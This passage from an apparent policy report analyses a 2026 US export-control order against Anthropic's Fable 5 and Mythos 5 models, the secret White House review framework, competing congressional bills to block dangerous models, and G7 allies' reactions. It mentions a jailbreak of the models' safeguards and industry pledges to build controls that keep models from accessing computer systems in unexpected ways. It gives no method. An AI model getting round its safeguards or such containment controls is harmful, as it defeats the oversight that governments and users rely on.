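| Conditions for lifting (8 to 11) | What criteria apply, how long will it take, and who decides? | The withdrawal letter records Anthropic's undertakings but sets no general test |

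The members asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order. It is unclear whether the department ever replied in writing. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and to question the basis for restricting Anthropic, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They wanted clear public rules set by law instead of changing instructions from the White House.

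#### Evidence for the developer

The government had less reason to withhold the evidence from Anthropic than from the public. Anthropic already had the model and knew its weaknesses better than any outsider. It had also reportedly heard about the jailbreak from Amazon before the government did. Yet Anthropic says officials gave it only a verbal description of the evidence.

A developer cannot fix a weakness, or show that it is minor, unless it knows what officials have found. Officials may have had further evidence that they could not send to a private company. But some of Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). If so, the government probably had a way to brief at least a few of the company's staff in confidence.

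#### Equal treatment of rival models

The members asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model, because restricting a single product does little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, made the same point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), saying "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." He also called the government's approach "very ad hoc".

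Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials applied the same standard to OpenAI and Anthropic. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but imposed an export control on Anthropic. Yet OpenAI had described the strongest version of GPT-5.6, Sol, as "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity benchmark, Fortune (2026) reported. There may have been a good reason for the difference in treatment. OpenAI had not yet released its model, and its safeguards may have been stronger.

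### Section 4817 and the public list

The members also asked whether the department had followed the procedure in section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technology. They cited paragraph (b)(2), but the duty to invite public comment is actually in subsection (a). The procedure has three steps:

1. Under subsection (a), the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security. They can use classified information. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would work. The public must have a chance to comment.
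2. Under subsection (b)(1), the Commerce Department controls the technologies that the agencies have identified. It may do so at first by writing to a single company.
3. Under subsection (b)(2), the department works with other agencies to decide how strict the control should be for different countries and users.

Congress therefore expected officials to use classified evidence and public comment in the same process. It also allowed them to send a quick letter, but only after the first step, identifying the technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, may be right that is-informed letters generally need no formal sign-off, but that does not settle whether a letter based on section 4817 can skip that step.

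In November 2018, BIS published a notice asking which technologies it should control within 14 broad categories, including artificial intelligence, which covered neural networks and language processing. The government could point to this notice, but BIS did not identify any technologies to control in it and published it more than seven years before Fable 5. The procedure does not apply to the order's other legal ground, the risk of military-intelligence use, so failing to follow it would not necessarily have made the whole order unlawful.

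#### Temporary listing under 0Y521

BIS can act quickly and publicly. In 2012 it created a series of temporary classifications, called 0Y521, for items not yet on the control list. They cover items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

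The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the State and Defense departments to add an item. It then publishes a description, and exporters need a licence for every country except Canada. The entry expires after a year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent place on the list or extends the entry, which it can do twice.

BIS has already used the series for AI. In January 2020 it listed certain software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images, such as satellite images. The control took effect on the day of publication, and the public then had 60 days to comment. BIS later extended the control.

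Such an entry would have let every developer read the description and check its own models against it. The State Department would have taken part, and the control would have had an expiry date. But Anthropic's customers would have had no more notice than Lutnick's letter gave them.

Officials may have had a practical reason to prefer a letter. An entry that described an ability rather than a product could also have covered OpenAI's and Google's models and shut down far more services. But if the ability was dangerous enough to justify the order, restricting those models too would have been consistent.

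### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to give developers a regular way to deal with the government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

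The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, and officials shortened the period after lobbying.

Officials have described the order as ruling out compulsory approval. When OpenAI was preparing to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, a White House official denied that the company had needed clearance. Citing the executive order, the official said, "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

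The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A developer that submits a model for the full 30 days has no legal protection against an is-informed letter the day after launch.

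#### The unpublished framework

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June, it said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases" (The National, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

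The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order makes the test and threshold secret but does not classify the framework. An official defended withholding it by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which does not explain what harm publication would do.

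The public knows about the framework only through people familiar with the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. The government will hold the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, while the developer's staff may have limited access.

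Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine the safeguards that users will face, but the developer then learns of any problem when a delay costs the most. The review also ends before release, whereas Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after launch. Reporting on the framework does not explain how officials would respond to such a discovery.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is an odd gap for security, because officials cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. Nolan reports that opinions on the exemption differ even among those it seems to favour. Some expect it to help smaller companies catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

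Groups with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked in September for the text to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it on 10 September.

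Secrecy also weakens each developer's position in talks with the government. RUSI argues that without a common standard, companies have to negotiate their terms one by one, and that having one would make pressure easier to resist. A small laboratory that was not at the meeting cannot tell when officials depart from the framework, unlike a large company that has read it.

#### The September accord and its deadlines

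On 29 September six companies signed a separate agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other".

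The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

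Unlike the August framework, these deadlines are public, so outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The pledges also commit only the companies, so a developer could keep every promise and still not know what would lead the government to restrict its model.

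By early December, OpenAI's "repeatable process" had become a confidential preview for closed models and a set of promises about self-regulation. Developers could repeat the preview with each new model, but they still had no public rule on when the government would order a model withdrawn or what they would have to do to restore access.

### Four proposals for a blocking power

Congress could set such a rule. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Franklin, who had also signed the June letter, was a sponsor. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that considers the bill unusually promising, says it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian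 agency, where people can see and question it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival proposals have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how the government would get to that point:

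- The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

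Requiring approval before release protects users from losing a model they already depend on, because they never get an unapproved one. It also moves the burden of proof, since the government could keep a model off the market without showing that it is dangerous. If the regulator were slow or did not respond, the effect could be the same as a ban. Approval also does not by itself settle what should happen if someone finds a serious jailbreak three days after launch.

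Evaluators inside the company would probably notice problems earlier. Officials could then raise a concern months before release, while the developer had time to fix it, rather than telephoning on a Friday afternoon. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may become too sympathetic to it.

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models is not tied to a binding safety standard, so it could be used against dangers that nobody had predicted. But developers would find it harder to know in advance what would keep their models on the market, which was also the problem in June.

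#### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic has also proposed a blocking power, so its complaint about the June order can be compared with its own plans. In its 12 June statement, the company called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic made its first proposal the same month. *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The authority would apply when there was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and violators would pay penalties based on their global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The detailed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion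 on AI research and development.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the bill would set a much higher bar for blocking a model, requiring the government to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

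Technical grounding is the part of Anthropic's own standard that the bill meets best. Officials would have to present evidence to a judge, and the company could normally answer it and appeal. Unlicensed evaluators weaken this advantage because a judge could have trouble telling careful tests from poor ones.

The bill does less well on transparency. A court case would be far more open than a letter the government never released, but the company circulated the draft privately, and the public learned of it from a leak. Private circulation is common in lobbying, but it is awkward for a company that had criticised the government for lacking transparency four months earlier.

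A court is less likely than a cabinet secretary to unfairly punish one company over an unrelated dispute. Anthropic has also asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. But fairness to the public matters too, and people in states with stricter laws could lose some protection.

The word "imminent" is the least clear part. On the public evidence, the government would probably have failed to meet that test in June, because no official has cited an attack in progress on the record. Anthropic could reasonably see that as the right result for a narrow jailbreak. But the same test might also keep officials from restricting a model with a universal jailbreak until attackers were about to use it, when a court order could come too late. The June proposal's "significant risk" standard would have let officials act earlier, but with more room for error.

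A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days at first. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private. A law could allow a similar order under the lower threshold from Anthropic's first proposal, and require the government to prove its case at a full hearing before the order is extended. The Commerce Department kept its June order in force for 18 days without showing its evidence to a judge.

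These provisions concern American agencies, courts and developers. A British hospital that lost access to a model would still have to ask its own government to intervene.

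## How allied governments and AI companies responded

Most allied leaders accepted that Anthropic's new models could be dangerous. They objected to losing access along with America's adversaries, and they asked Washington to restore it. Few complained about the lack of warning, although nobody appears to have told them the order was coming. The AI companies mostly took positions that matched their commercial interests.

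### Objections to the restriction itself

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said during a visit to Ireland that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said Canadians would be at fault only if they accepted it and failed to diversify.

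Carney was using the order to argue for a policy he already had, which was to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. More than 70 per cent of Canada's exports go to the United States. He also had a reason to be polite, because Canada's free trade agreement with the United States and Mexico was up for renewal.

President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, was more critical. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) quotes him as saying it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but calling their reaction "strictly nationalist". In *G7 – Press conference*, Macron (2026) said he too wanted to keep these models away from authoritarian regimes, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He and the Trump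 administration thus disagreed mainly about which foreigners to exclude.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised the United States for making AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

The French deputy Xavier Albertini asked what France could fall back on if a foreign power cut off its access to AI again (Albertini, in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). The finance minister, Roland Lescure, replied that the move had backfired, since American companies had lost the models too. He compared the Trump administration to the gardener in an old French film who gets soaked with his own hose, and he expected officials to reconsider within days. Albertini also told parliament that cybersecurity was a pretext for a "strategy of domination", a charge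 that Lescure did not repeat.

Security specialists objected to the restriction more strongly than any government did. In their open letter of 14 June, they wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also asked the government to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process in future. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and DW later reported more than 170.

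Chatham House adds that a ban on foreigners keeps out AI safety institutes in allied countries, which weakens the evidence that governments would need to share in a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order's terms shut out the institute's British staff just when officials were worried about those safeguards.

### Unequal treatment of allies

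The European Commission said that US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It did not ask the United States to give up the controls.

Lutnick's order treated all foreigners alike. It did distinguish them from Americans, as export controls normally do. But the Commission had a point about the jailbreak, which would work as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Hamburg. Nationality is more relevant to the other risk Lutnick named, that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, although that risk differs between Germany and Russia.

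Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the order ended the offer days later. Some American banks had been using an early version since April. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had Mythos when the order came.

Von der Leyen argued that including Europe was in America's own interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told the leaders at Evian. If attackers break into a German bank through a flaw that Mythos could have found, American banks that trade with it may suffer too.

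Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the potential of the new technologies "should be available for all countries" and hoped for close coordination with the US government, The National reported. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and a guest at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW. Both described wider access than Macron's cooperation between democracies. Taken literally, Merz's words would include China, but he probably did not mean that, since Europeans were then lobbying for special status as American partners.

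#### Britain's request for an exemption

Britain asked for an exemption of its own. Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that officials in Downing Street began calling people across the US administration. One person with knowledge of the talks told reporters there were "security issues to consider".

By Tuesday 16 June the request had apparently failed. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, describes the source as close to Trump. Officials also indicated that if they relaxed the controls, they would probably do so for the whole world, as they did two weeks later.

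No named US official publicly refused the request, but an anonymous one told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the purpose was to protect American technology (Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026)). That reasoning holds if the aim was to keep the technology in American hands. But if the aim was to stop Chinese or Russian intelligence officers from using it, officials could have exempted British organisations that checked their users, much as they later exempted the foreign employees of listed American organisations.

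#### The White House's reply

A White House official responded that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working to address the security concerns about Anthropic's model (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, said the administration was dealing with security concerns "that affect both the United States and our allies" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

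Neither promised that allies would regain access or said whether anyone had used the open line before 12 June. Trump was less diplomatic, saying in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially".

### Whether any ally had warning

No allied government has said publicly that the United States told it about the order in advance, and no US official has claimed that it did. Allies' behavior also suggests surprise. Replying to Midy in parliament, Lescure spoke of the *effarement*, or dismay, "that we all felt" during the night of Friday to Saturday (*Accès à Fable 5*). British officials were seeking an exemption after the order, although they would have had a better chance of getting one before it.

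The timing left European governments little opportunity to react. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 10:21 pm London time (11:21 pm in Paris) and finished shutting down the models at about 4 am Paris time.

Carney said he had talked with Macron about AI for 45 minutes that Friday night. They may have discussed the order or prepared for the summit, where AI was already on the agenda. Either way, the conversation is not evidence that Washington had warned them.

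British officials could still have received a private warning that they were unable to disclose. Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. But a formal diplomatic warning is unlikely, because Jeffrey Kessler later testified that the order had no interagency review.

#### Complaints about the suddenness

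Several politicians described the order as the use of a "kill switch", an American power to cut other countries off from AI. Europeans had feared such a power for some time, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, writes that the order confirmed this fear. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that everyone in Britain had lost access to the most advanced AI "by a decision taken in another country".

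They concluded that their countries needed their own AI. Narayan called for "sovereign AI capability", meaning models and computers under national control, and Britain already had a £500 million fund for that purpose. Lescure told parliament that the French prime minister had announced another €650 million that morning for research, infrastructure and companies. He also said that a French firm, ChapsVision, would replace the American company Palantir at France's domestic intelligence agency. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted to reserve part of the European market for European technology, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

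Some of these plans predated the order, but it gave ministers a good argument for them. The European Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada had published its national AI strategy the week before the order.

Building a domestic industry takes years, but a few weeks' notice would have let a hospital test a replacement model. Yet no G7 leader is reported to have asked Washington for a minimum notice period. The leaders may have thought that asking would concede America's right to cut them off, or may have cared more about regaining access that week.

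The clearest request for prior consultation came from the United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G7. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process". Countries could then apply similar controls together, he said, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### What the AI companies wanted

On the last day of the summit, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from smaller companies in Europe, Canada, Japan and India.

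OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" that would set standards for testing models, analyze their risks impartially and help governments cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. In his reported remarks, he did not ask for the order against Anthropic to be lifted.

OpenAI gained from its rival's trouble at first. The EU, for example, could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it had no access to Mythos. But officials could restrict OpenAI's models in the same way, and nine days after the lunch OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at their request. A shared international standard would make such requests more predictable. It would probably also suit a company that can afford a lot of testing better than a start-up.

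Google does not appear to have taken a public position on the order, although Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, sat next to Trump at the lunch. Google had reason to stay quiet, because a long shutdown would have helped it compete with Anthropic for customers but hurt its investment in the company.

**Anthropic.** Amodei discussed options for European access with Macron, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Days before the order, Anthropic had filed plans for a stock market listing that it hoped would raise tens of billions of dollars. Investors would want to know whether it could keep selling its best models abroad.

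Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that the lunch had produced several proposals on governing AI and a consensus that "we need something". He told the leaders that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. China now holds second place. Cohere would be an obvious candidate for any public money that G7 governments spent on taking that place.

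The French company Mistral has long presented its models as a way to avoid depending on American providers, so the order helped its sales pitch regardless of what its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at the lunch. Semafor reported that Mistral was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value. Mistral could offer customers more protection from an American order, but it had no model as capable as Mythos.

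Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian developer Domyn, told Politico that he did not blame Trump. He said US officials "were pushed and forced to take action" because Anthropic had advertised how good its models were at finding software flaws. As a competitor, Sharka had an interest in blaming Anthropic, but the company had been warning about Mythos for months.

### The trusted-partner proposal at Evian

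At the summit's opening dinner on Monday 15 June, several delegations talked with Lutnick about having the United States exempt selected "trusted partners" from the ban. These partners would be able to use advanced American models while other foreigners remained excluded. The Financial Times first reported the idea, and three diplomatic sources confirmed it to Reuters.

Accounts differ on who proposed it. One Reuters source said that representatives of several countries had discussed the idea with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for CEPA, states that Lutnick pitched it. Macron promoted it, leading talks on the subject with leaders and executives on Wednesday, according to Bloomberg. An offer from Lutnick would mean that the Trump administration was ready to distinguish allies from adversaries, three days after an order that did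 not, while a request from the allies would show only that he was willing to listen.

The delegates had not decided whether a trusted partner would be a country or a company. A second source told Reuters that it could be either.

Supporters presented the plan as shared defence against China, arguing that allies with the best models could repair their software before Chinese attackers found the flaws. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* points out that this appeal used Washington's own language. Macron also argued, according to Stargardter, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment.

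#### What the leaders agreed

On 17 June, the G7 leaders issued the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, they asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance. They also asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate" and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. The statement does not mention trusted partners or access to models.

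The same statement includes a call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The call comes in a passage about energy and other commodities after the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, although its wording could be mistaken for a reference to the order. An ally could quote it to the Commerce Department but probably wouldn't persuade anyone.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) cites another summit commitment, to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models. Shared evaluations could help an allied government judge whether a model is as dangerous as Washington thinks, but they would not give that government the right to use the model.

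Macron described a more ambitious agreement to reporters, saying the leaders wanted to build a platform where several democracies could set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said, and ministers were to finish the work in September. He also expected progress within weeks on access to American models. The leaders' statement includes neither the platform nor a plan for access.

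### What came of the proposal

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of partners use Mythos 5 again, but every organisation on it was American. Four days later he withdrew the order, which ended the ban the allies had wanted to be exempt from. Macron's forecast of wider access within weeks came true for Fable 5, but this happened because the controls ended for everyone.

Access to Mythos 5 remained selective. Axios reported on 2 July that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with the company's plan to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said on 1 July that the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic, so the EU was still negotiating. Chatham House nevertheless assumed the next day that the EU had regained its access.

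An EU delegation was in the United States at the time to plan a regular technology dialogue, which was expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier ruled out changing laws in exchange for better access, saying that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

In July the US government took a larger part in choosing who could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who told CNBC that officials were dictating which companies got access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this through their own cybersecurity programmes. It also includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The two statements are compatible, since officials can choose a model's first users without formally approving its release.

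By September a "trusted partner" programme existed, but it was for companies that wanted to use advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America and reports that people outside the administration are confused about how the programme works. The programme probably stems more from the executive order of 2 June, which already provided for officials to help choose early users, than from the talks at Evian.

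By early December 2026 no government had announced an agreement that gave allied countries access to American models as trusted partners.

### What trusted-partner status would mean

"Trusted" status has depended on the current judgement of a company or a few officials, although the word suggests a settled relationship.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who chose the partners | Public test | Could access end without notice? |
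|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | Anthropic, with US officials involved | None | Yes; Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked |
| Commerce Department list, 26 June | The department | None | Yes; Lutnick could change the list "at any time" |
| G7 proposal, June | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House programme, by September | The administration | None known | Not known |

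#### Countries or companies

If the United States granted access by country, a small software firm in Leeds would have the same access as a large British bank, even if it knew no one in Washington. But US officials would have to rely on the British government to keep out front companies and stolen accounts.

Choosing individual companies lets officials check each one's security and ownership. The spring dispute over a South Korean telecommunications firm shows why they might prefer this. Officials reportedly suspected that the firm had ties to China, and trusted status for South Korea as a whole would not have removed that suspicion. But small companies, unlike big ones, usually can't afford to apply.

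#### The test

A partner could qualify for access by being secure or by being useful. Chicago Policy Review favours a security test, under which allies with access to the strongest models would commit to common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit how they pass the technology on. Outsiders could check whether allies meet at least some of these conditions.

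According to Axios, trust in Trump's alliances depends on how much a partner helps the United States win the AI race. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI, but they were still shut out of Mythos that week. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't".

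A partner would also need to know which models its status covered. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear at the end of July what the US government counted as a frontier model.

#### Revocation

A provider can end a partner's hosted access as fast as Anthropic ended everyone's on 12 June, and the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose its controls. Trusted status would therefore make a British bank no safer from an overnight order unless the United States promised to give notice or to act only in defined emergencies.

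Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States and its allies agree in advance on what determines an ally's level of access to AI models, when the United States can restrict it, and what protects an ally from abrupt withdrawal. Revoking access would then be an emergency measure "rather than a routine instrument of leverage". The Trump administration has not publicly responded to any of these points.

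#### Access as a privilege

CEPA bases its objection on this uncertainty. Granados Hernández warns that access would become "a privilege that Washington can grant or remove at will", with allies scrambling for places on the list. A government that wanted to stay on the list might hesitate to fine an American technology company or oppose the United States on trade, even without a threat from Washington.

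Chatham House is more concerned about the countries left out, and expects a scheme for selected countries to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without. Kenya and Brazil, both guests at Evian, use much of the same software as the G7 countries, so attackers can exploit the same flaws there. Modi's call for inclusive access would be hard to reconcile with a short list of allies, even one that included India.

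#### Different models for different countries

The United States could also give every country some access but reserve the strongest versions for its closest partners. According to Chicago Policy Review, Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states are likely to negotiate for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Other countries might get weaker versions, with closer monitoring and less notice before losing access.

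American arms sales are similar, since the United States sometimes keeps its best equipment and sells allies a less capable version. But a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, whereas a provider can weaken a hosted model at any time. An ally might not notice the change unless it tested the model regularly.

Some allies have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan has advanced chip factories, and the Gulf states have money and energy. Chicago Policy Review cautions that such leverage may not last, because the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more it wants to build a replacement at home.

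#### Whether some access is better than none

Supporters of a trusted-partner scheme can reply that a revocable privilege is still better than a ban. This was true for a European bank in mid-June, which had no access to Mythos. A few weeks with the model might have been enough to find and repair the most serious flaws in the bank's systems, and the repairs would have lasted even if Washington later removed the bank from the list. Granados Hernández herself writes that cooperation with allies "may be the only realistic solution", since a complete ban on foreigners is hard to enforce.

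The reply works best for Mythos 5, because Anthropic never offered that model to the public. Someone had to choose its users, and a scheme agreed with allies would at least give those allies a say in the choice. Fable 5, however, was on general sale until the evening of 12 June. Restricting it to a list of trusted partners would have restored access for some large foreign organisations, but not for the programmers and small firms that had been paying for it.

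## Whether the restriction damaged trust

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign governments and companies good reason to doubt that American AI would stay available. It is harder to show that the lack of consultation caused these doubts, because many of them already had such doubts and an order with months of warning would still have cut off their access.

### Three kinds of trust

Trust in supply is the belief that a model will still be available next month. Trust in fair treatment is the belief that the US government will not treat an ally like an adversary, and trust in good faith is the belief that American officials call a model dangerous because they think it is, not for commercial or political gain.

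These beliefs can change separately. A British bank could accept everything US officials said about Mythos 5 and still expect to lose the model.

The actions of governments and companies are usually better evidence about trust than their statements, because politicians have reasons to sound angrier or more polite than they are.

| Trust in | Signs that it is falling | Signs that it is rising |
|---|---|---|
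| Supply | Customers move work to other countries' models or pay to keep a substitute ready | Customers sign longer contracts and use American models for critical work |
| Fair treatment | Allies retaliate or stay out of American-led schemes | Allies join those schemes and accept restrictions without asking for exemptions |
| Good faith | Allies wait for their own test results before acting on an American warning | Allies act on American warnings at once and put their names to them |

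All these signs can mislead. A company may keep a second model because the first one sometimes breaks down, and a government may join an American scheme because it has no better option.

### The argument from surprise

The claim that acting without consultation damaged trust, and that this matters for safety, rests on three premises:

1. Foreign users and governments could not have foreseen the cut-off.
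2. The surprise, more than the loss of access, caused their distrust.
3. Their distrust reduces cooperation on AI safety.

If all three are true, the United States could have protected safety cooperation by giving warning, even if it had then imposed the same restriction. But it would not follow that the government had to consult anyone, because published criteria or a month's notice would also have made the order less of a surprise. Consultation adds something only if allied governments could have used it to check the evidence or change the plan.

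### How foreseeable the order was

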